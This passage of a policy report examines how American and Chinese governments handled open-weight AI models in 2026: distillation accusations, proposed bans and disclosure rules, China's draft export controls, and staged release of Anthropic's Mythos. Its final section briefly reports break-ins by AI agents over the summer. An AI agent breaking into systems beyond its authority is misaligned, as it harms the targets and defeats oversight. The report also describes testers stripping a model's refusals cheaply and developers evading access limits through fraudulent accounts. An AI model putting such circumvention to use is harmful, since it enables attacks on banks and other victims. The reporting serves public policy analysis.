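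American developers had been making similar accusations since February. OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits to collect its models' answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios made a similar accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

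Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, followed on September 8 with a joint advisory about Chinese distillation. They concluded that six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### How much distillation explains

There is good evidence that Chinese companies queried American models in bulk under false pretenses. Anthropic can count accounts and requests on its own servers. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and the agencies agreed with them. The three developers compete with Moonshot, but they would have had little reason to invent the same pattern separately.

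How much Fable 5 contributed to K3 is much less clear. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Fable 5 was on sale from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1, so Moonshot could have queried it for little more than three weeks before Kratsios's accusation. That might have been long enough to collect answers for the final stage of training, but not to build a new model from them. Moonshot could have been copying older Claude models for much longer.

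The six companies copied little text compared with the amount used to train a model. Even if they took 100 billion tokens between them, a generous reading of "billions", that would be less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a fairly small number of worked solutions from a stronger model can teach a weaker one to reason better. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and found that it considerably shortened development. Distillation probably helped Moonshot catch up faster, but it cannot account for K3 as a whole.

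Better evidence may come as copying becomes harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defenses that Anthropic introduced in October. The company limited users' ability to alter a conversation's history, set up a system to detect bulk copying, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. It said the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract had fallen by 90 to 99 percent as a result. Kratsios had argued in April that models built on distillation might not keep their abilities as detection improved. If he was right, Chinese developers should fall further behind American ones in 2027, unless they switch to copying less protected American models.

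The administration calls distillation theft, while the agencies' advisory describes violations of the American companies' terms of use. Violating those terms may give Anthropic a claim against Moonshot, but it does not by itself make it illegal for an American company to run K3.

### The measures available

Officials and members of Congress discussed measures that would bind very different people.

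| Measure | Who must obey | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone who exports US-controlled items to the developer | The developer loses suppliers; Americans can still download its models | No reported listing over distillation |
| Sanctions | All Americans | No payments to the developer or contracts with it | Threatened in July, not imposed |
| Liability for hosts | Download sites and cloud companies | Hosts drop risky models; existing copies still work | Not adopted |
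| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | Chinese models disappear from public systems | Adopted in part |
| Security warning | Nobody | Companies learn of a risk and decide for themselves | Adopted in September for distillation |
| Disclosure of use | Companies that use Chinese models | Customers learn which model a company runs | Under discussion |
| Ban on private use | All American companies and users | Law-abiding users must switch | Not adopted |

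The Entity List has little effect on a published model. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already listed when it released a model that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. A listing restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a model sends the developer nothing. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology and might persuade cautious American companies to avoid its models, but it would not make K3 illegal to use.

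Sanctions are broader, but they mainly stop transactions, and free models involve few. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Sanctions would have more effect on models with newer licenses, because some of these require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which an American company could not sign with a sanctioned developer. The exemption for "informational materials" in sanctions law might protect ordinary downloads. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), a bill proposed in April by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider both sanctioning them and adding them to the Commerce Department's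 blacklist.

Liability would fall on companies that the government can easily reach. If download sites and cloud companies had to pay for harm done with any model they offered, few would keep offering capable Chinese models. Hosts might drop American open models too, since they can't predict which model an attacker will choose.

Governments have most readily restricted their own use of Chinese AI. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed the next month. In December 2025, Congress passed a defense act that ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI. Baksh and Friedman (2025) reported in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* that a broader bill to keep foreign adversaries' AI out of all federal agencies had bipartisan sponsors in June 2025.

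Two later proposals would extend the restrictions to products built on Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. The Senate's version of the next defense act lists ten developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and would also cover models substantially derived from theirs. Neither proposal was law when Zhou described them in mid-October. Zhou expects such rules to influence private companies too, because a company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a separate product for its other customers.

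The government has not always followed this policy itself. In September Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### The July letters

Startups that build on open models published a letter on July 22, the day of Kratsios's accusation. Two days later, amid speculation that the administration would restrict open models, Nvidia and Microsoft led a much larger campaign. Huang's first post on X linked to their letter, which more than 270 organizations eventually signed. Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the signatories wanted the United States to build a "strong, open ecosystem" of its own and warned against restrictions that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

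The letter defended open models in general, so companies could sign it for different reasons. Chip and cloud companies profit from Chinese models as well as American ones. Palantir builds software around other companies' models, so it benefits from a choice of suppliers. Meta has mixed interests, because limits on publication would harm its own open models, but a ban on Chinese ones would remove some of its toughest competitors.

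OpenAI signed the letter after it was published, without much publicity, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. It earns most of its money from closed models but has published open-weight ones since August 2025, so limits on publishing open-weight models would have affected it too. It may also have wanted to avoid the criticism that Anthropic received for not signing.

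Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models too. So although officials described Anthropic as Moonshot's victim, the company was not asking them to ban K3. Outside experts also opposed a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, called for mandatory safety testing of all models, wherever they come from. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, warned against ignoring the national security risks.

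The letters probably influenced the administration somewhat, though it already disliked regulating AI. Officials later considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because disclosure would not anger industry, according to Reuters' sources.

### How many Americans use Chinese models

Nobody has measured the share of American AI work that runs on Chinese models. The available figures come from sources that each see only part of the market:

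- **Downloads.** Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year, according to the House committees' November report, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A download may come from any country, and one developer may download the same model many times or never use it.
- **Paid requests.** OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers buy access to many models, found that Chinese models were its three most used in October, measured by tokens. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its customers are probably more price-conscious than most.
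- **Company records.** Airbnb uses a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run.

The company records are the most reliable of these, but the committees chose the companies because they already knew the companies used Chinese models. Airbnb says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen it has substantially retrained. These figures show that large American companies find Chinese models good enough for everyday work, but they don't show that the companies depend on them.

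Spending would be a poor measure of how much Chinese open-weight models are used in the United States. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on American servers pays the Chinese developer nothing, so its use of the model does not appear in trade figures or the developer's accounts.

### The House committees' case

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, made the fullest case for restrictions on November 20. They had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The inquiry also considered whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

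The chairs compared Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. In the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairs argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can adapt and rename them. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

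They also cite evidence that Beijing wants other countries to become dependent on Chinese technology. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of exporting cheaply and creating lasting ties to Chinese technology. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would hurt companies that rely on them.

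The companies' answers weaken the comparison with Huawei. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash estimated it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could replace most others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. Dependence would become a bigger problem if companies built many complex products around Chinese models and American developers offered no good replacement.

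Hidden flaws are a better reason to keep the models out of sensitive systems. The chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A buyer who tested a model only on ordinary programming tasks might never notice this flaw. The committees were less alarmed about privacy, acknowledging that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

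The most serious danger they describe comes from attackers. In September an American frontier developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Z.ai's model initially refused about 95 percent of dangerous requests, but testers lowered the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent at an estimated cost of $4,400.

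Attackers were already using cheaper models. In late September and early October, an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

These attacks are a good reason to worry about capable open-weight models, but not a reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service. An American rule on commercial use would not have stopped the South Korean intruder. The committees also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and they noted that American companies use some of the same model families as the Chinese army. These findings show that the models have military uses, but Chinese forces could have used them even if no American company had.

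The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs would keep Chinese models out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. Federal agencies and their contractors could use them for government work only with a waiver, which would rarely be available. The chairs also want a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an initiative to develop American ones. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, predicts that companies will otherwise ignore security risks to save money. His prediction supports limits where a failure would harm the public, because the company would not suffer all of that harm itself.

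### The disclosure plan and relations with Beijing

Two days before the House report, Reuters described a milder proposal under discussion in the administration. The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies post a notice on their websites if they used Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026). Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the proposal was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed the proposal.

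Airbnb could post a notice at almost no cost, but its effect would depend on whether guests cared which model answered their questions. Other companies would find it harder to comply because they may not know which models their suppliers use. Before the developer's discovery, a company that bought Cursor could not easily have known that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model. A disclosure rule would therefore need the bill of materials that the House chairs proposed. If the rule worked, it would also give officials a list of companies that use Chinese models, which would make a later ban easier to enforce.

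Diplomacy helps to explain the administration's caution. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, and President Trump met him again in Shenzhen on November 19, striking a notably warm tone. The House chairs released their report hours after Trump returned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In November, a scandal over Huang's personal conduct weakened him as the best-known defender of open models and led to renewed calls in Washington for a tougher policy on China.

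But good relations with Beijing did not rule out every measure. The three security agencies published their advisory 16 days before Xi's visit. BIS had been working on the issue of remote access to advanced chips since the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, and it issued its rule against such access on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. That rule could do more to slow Moonshot's next model than a warning to its American users, and it affects far fewer American companies than a ban on Chinese models would. Domestic opposition therefore probably mattered as much as diplomacy in protecting the models.

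By early December, the United States still had no general federal ban on using Chinese open-weight models. An American company could download K3 and build a product on it without permission, unless a contract or a rule for government suppliers forbade it.

### Whether a ban could work once copies exist

A ban on private use would first affect American cloud companies and download sites, which could remove K3 within days. Large companies would stop using their copies because a violation might cost more than replacing the model, and because their auditors and customers could ask about it. Copies would remain on foreign sites and private computers, where American officials could do little about them. A court would have to consider whether the First Amendment protects access to the model.

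Models improve quickly, so a company that kept a banned copy of K3 would soon have an outdated model, and it would have trouble using Moonshot's later versions openly. A ban could therefore reduce businesses' dependence on Chinese models, even though nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. It would not stop an attacker from downloading the next version from a foreign site.

Enforcement would be hardest for models derived from Chinese ones. The Senate's proposal covers several ways of making them, including fine-tuning a model, merging its weights with another model's, and quantizing it, which means storing the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. An investigator who has both files can often recognize such changes by comparing the weights, but if a company offers only hosted access, the investigator can see only the model's answers. Distillation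 is even harder to prove because the new model may share no weights with the original.

The proposal would restrict models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, but it is difficult to decide how much derivation is substantial. Thomson Reuters says it has substantially retrained its version of Qwen, but it still started with Alibaba's weights. A broad definition would force many American companies to abandon their own work, while a narrow one would let them avoid the ban by retraining a model slightly.

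Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For Chinese developers, the clearest chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, which they need to train and serve new models. Chip controls do not affect existing copies of K3.

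### American alternatives

The simplest way to reduce the use of Chinese models would be to offer better ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbor for open models. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairs asked Trump to give American open-model developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. The administration had reportedly already exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety reviews (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

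Companies have begun to fill the gap, including Meta with Muse Glimmer and Nvidia with Nemotron. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each query, which keeps the cost down. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

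Shortly before Ergo's release, American open models still trailed Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking the House committees had reviewed by November, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But a company may not need the highest-scoring model for customer service, and could accept a slightly weaker one to avoid political trouble.

Better American models would make a ban on Chinese ones easier to pass, because users would lose less. Such models could also divide the companies that signed the July letter. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia now have open models that compete with Moonshot's, so a ban limited to Chinese models might help them. Startups would still want the cheapest good model, and cloud companies would still want to offer every model their customers request. But if enough customers switched to American models by choice, Congress would have less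 reason to act.

American open-weight models would do little to reduce the danger from attackers, because someone who wants to hack a bank can download Ergo as easily as K3 and try to remove its refusals. If officials want to restrict open weights because the weights help attackers, they will have to explain why people should still be allowed to download an equally capable American model.

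## China's controls on sending AI technology abroad

Foreigners could download Kimi K3 because the Chinese government let Moonshot publish it. Chinese law already gave officials several ways to keep technology in the country, and in October 2026 they proposed applying one of them to large AI models. So far the government has treated a company that sold its technology to an American buyer more harshly than companies that give their models away.

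### The legal tools

China's commerce and science ministries have kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains that nobody may export the technologies in the catalogue's first part, and that exporters need permission for those in the second, much longer part. China has separate lists for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. According to the law firm Steptoe, the ministries can add technologies to the catalogue on grounds as broad as the public interest.

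China's Export Control Law of 2020 governs military and dual-use items. In October 2025 the commerce ministry applied export controls to trade between foreign countries for the first time, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese license to ship certain rare-earth products between those countries, but China suspended the rule a month later during a trade truce with Washington.

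A third set of rules, in force since 2021, lets an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, block foreign investments on security grounds. The Foreign Investment Law makes the office's decisions final.

### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump was trying to force the Beijing company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On August 28 China added 23 items to the restricted part of the catalogue. One was technology for "personalized information recommendation services", in White & Case's translation. CSET notes that the state news agency Xinhua linked two of the additions to TikTok, though the list did not name the app. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Xinhua that ByteDance should apply for a license if it planned to export such technology, according to Gulf News' *China late on Friday revised a list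 of technologies*.

Beijing could now block the export of TikTok's algorithm, but it did not have to use that power in 2020 because US judges blocked Trump's ban on the app. President Biden later withdrew the ban. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Chinese officials accepted a deal in September 2025 that included licensing the algorithm, and in January 2026 a joint venture controlled by non-Chinese investors took over the American business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture and licensed the algorithm to it. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data.

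The catalogue probably helped ByteDance keep ownership of the algorithm. But ByteDance also had a commercial reason not to sell technology it uses in its other markets.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It had moved staff and technology from China to Singapore before Meta bought it in late December 2025. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) gives the price as about $2 billion. WTOP (2026) reported that Meta promised Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. Those promises might have reassured Washington, but they also meant China would lose the company completely.

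In January the commerce ministry announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. Cui Fan had already called for an investigation. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were considering whether Manus had needed an export license for its move to Singapore.

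Quartz (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reported that in March the authorities called Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. The restriction applied to two people during an investigation and is not evidence of a general travel ban on AI engineers. Former Manus employees continued to work for Meta in Singapore.

On April 27 the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 investment rules. The review began under export law but ended under investment law, which made the government's task easier. It did not have to show that Manus had exported a listed technology, and the export catalogue had no specific entry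 for AI agents.

The order came four months after the deal closed. By then Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, Meta had begun adding Manus to its products, and Tencent and other investors had been paid, according to Capital Brief. The parties could return the shares and money, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned from Manus employees.

### The October 2026 draft

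Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) recalls that observers had predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually restrict open releases. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the first reported talks to June 2026 and says that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The companies consulted included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

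On October 16 the two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. It would ban exports of:

- models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law;
- high-performing agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure;
- technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code.

The restricted part would include models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive class of data. It would also include AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading capabilities. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the size limit.

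Counting weights is a cruder test than counting training operations. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 50 trillion tokens would have exceeded the threshold in the American rule of January 2025, but it has only a fifth as many weights as the Chinese limit. It would need a Chinese license only if its abilities or training data made it subject to the controls.

Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reprints answers in which the commerce ministry explained how the rules would apply to a restricted model.

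| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's website, app or programming interface | Not controlled |
| As a light version that runs on the customer's device | Not controlled |
| By downloading weights published before the controls | Not controlled |
| By downloading weights published later | Developer gets an automatic license |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Developer may get an automatic license |
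| As a full copy on the customer's own servers | Developer needs a license |

Suppose Moonshot wants to install a successor to K3, with more than 2 trillion weights, on the servers of a bank in Jakarta. It would need a license and might not get one. The company could still answer the bank's queries from China, or publish the weights for anyone, including the bank. The American rule had the same gap for open weights, but a Chinese developer would need a license even to publish them. Officials promise to grant that license almost as soon as the developer files.

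Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, including exports already in progress. Xinhua's *Two Ministries Seek Comments on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026) lists the covered transactions, including licensing Chinese technology for use abroad and transferring control of the technology's owner to a foreign party. If its technology was on the list, a Chinese company that sold itself to a foreign buyer, as Manus did, would now have to tell the ministry beforehand.

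A week later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote in *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. English-language reports such as *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) presented this as official approval, but the interim rules require registration and do not mention approval.

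The public could comment until November 15. The catalogue's previous revision went from a draft in January 2025 to a final version that July. At that pace, the AI entries would take effect around April 2027.

### Why Beijing has favored open release

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. Foreign customers who download a model supply their own chips, so the developer can gain users it doesn't have enough chips to serve itself. This has helped Chinese models spread abroad. So have their low prices and improving quality, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

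Open release also helps Chinese chipmakers. The Jamestown Foundation explains that these companies can adapt their chips directly to a model whose weights are public, which makes Nvidia's software less important. They need the help, since by one estimate the foundation cites, matching one Nvidia chip takes four of Huawei's.

The third benefit is diplomatic. China presents itself as a country that shares AI with poorer ones, and the October draft promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against treating that line as settled policy, because Xi's next point was about security and control. In the same speech he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response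 systems, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

The commerce ministry used similar language to justify the October draft, which it said would help to ensure that "AI remains under human control", as Chan reports. In the answers that Wallstreetcn reprinted, the ministry warned that AI tools for writing malicious code could harm China and the rest of the world if non-state groups or hostile actors obtained them. It also promised to support open-source development, so it evidently did not yet see these dangers as a reason to stop open releases. It could still cite the same dangers to defend stricter rules later.

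Capable open models may also endanger China itself, since an attacker can use one against a Chinese bank as easily as a South Korean one. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a policy change might be close, because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier. A better chip supply would weaken another reason for releasing models openly, since developers could serve more foreign customers themselves.

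### Companies' own decisions to close models

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights private or set conditions on their use. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, only as a hosted service. It runs a large cloud business and earns more when customers use its servers. In July 2025, Moonshot published Kimi K2 under a license that required very large businesses to display the model's name in their products. Both decisions came well before the reported talks with the government, so they were probably commercial.

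This pressure may grow. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026, and its new investors will presumably want it to earn more from its models. It will also become harder to tell commercial decisions from official ones. If a company holds back a model after a private meeting with the ministry, it has little reason to say whether the decision was its own or the ministry's.

### Whether Beijing finds restriction easier

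Beijing can act faster than Washington. The registration rule took effect the day it was announced, and no group like EFF could challenge it in court. Meta had far fewer ways to resist the NDRC than Nvidia and Oracle had to fight the American chip quotas.

Chinese companies influence the controls mostly in private, before the government publishes anything. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, that officials had repeatedly revised the AI entries since an early draft and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The account has an obvious reason to report this, but the generous exemptions make it believable. The government also wanted Chinese AI to spread abroad, so it had its own reasons to keep the controls light.

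This exemption should reassure foreign users less than a similar one in the United States, because the companies that won it could do little if the ministries withdrew it. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. Officials could simply stop granting the automatic licenses.

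China's draft would control AI hacking tools much like those that alarmed Washington. This weakens the broadest version of an argument that American opponents of restrictions often make, that rivals will not restrain themselves. But the draft would limit who outside China can have the tools without stopping Chinese developers from building them, and a government that keeps its best technology at home may be seeking an advantage as much as safety.

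The argument remains strong for open weights. If the US government stopped American developers from publishing a model, the October draft would still let foreigners download a Chinese one. An American restriction would accomplish more if China also stopped its developers from publishing their most capable new models.

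## Staged release and voluntary government review

American developers sometimes held back their most dangerous models in 2026, although no law required them to. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations it had selected. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, and in September six companies promised him they would hire outside auditors.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

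In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group and admits more users later. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The program began on April 7 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model for defense, such as scanning their own code, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens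 it returned.

On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, which gave officials some reason to doubt its new safeguards. Government testers later rated those safeguards highly, however.

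Anthropic disclosed in April that it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model, but did not say what the officials had asked for. Their later quarrel with the company over a South Korean customer suggests that they wanted a say in who received the model. Anthropic has kept access narrow since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organizations, and in October the company opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

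### Those left out

The European Commission waited months for access to Mythos, and until June it could not run its own tests on a model that might threaten European banks and hospitals. Smaller organizations were also waiting. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced security tools, but by June it had given access to roughly 200 organizations, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

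Wider access would not have solved the whole problem. Mozilla's Firefox team, which had early access, fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in one release, according to Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. But most open-source projects have far fewer people to fix bugs. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of the flaws, or 6 percent.

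A head start helps defenders only if they make the repairs before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's newest model reportedly reached about that level in September, after only five months.

### The June 2 order

The May draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the event. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, as Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, as quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The Miami Herald reported that the administration had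 also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the version he signed on June 2. It set up the following procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, which ones are "covered frontier models".
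2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

A company that wanted its partners to start on March 1 would therefore give officials access no earlier than January 30. The public would get the model after the partners, and the order sets no minimum interval between the two releases. The partner release resembles Glasswing, except that officials help choose the participants.

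The order covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what the section on model reviews authorizes, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already had. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Anthropic could not have sued him to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

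Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that they also withheld the test metrics and the start date. The text was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Who runs the tests

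The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the framework. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology has only a consulting role, although it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the most public record of testing models. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

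It did this with roughly 30 employees and a total of about $30 million since 2024. Rasser estimates that this is about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing were worth more than three times the $30 million, at the company's own prices. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year.

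The NSA is far larger and has its own expert hackers, but its budget is classified, so outsiders don't know how many people it has assigned to this work. The June order provided no new money. The testers also depend on the companies they test. Anthropic, for example, promised staff and computing power for government evaluations when it settled the Fable dispute. The testers' independence from politicians is doubtful too. Krikorian writes that the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June 12 order.

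### The September accord

On September 29, after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

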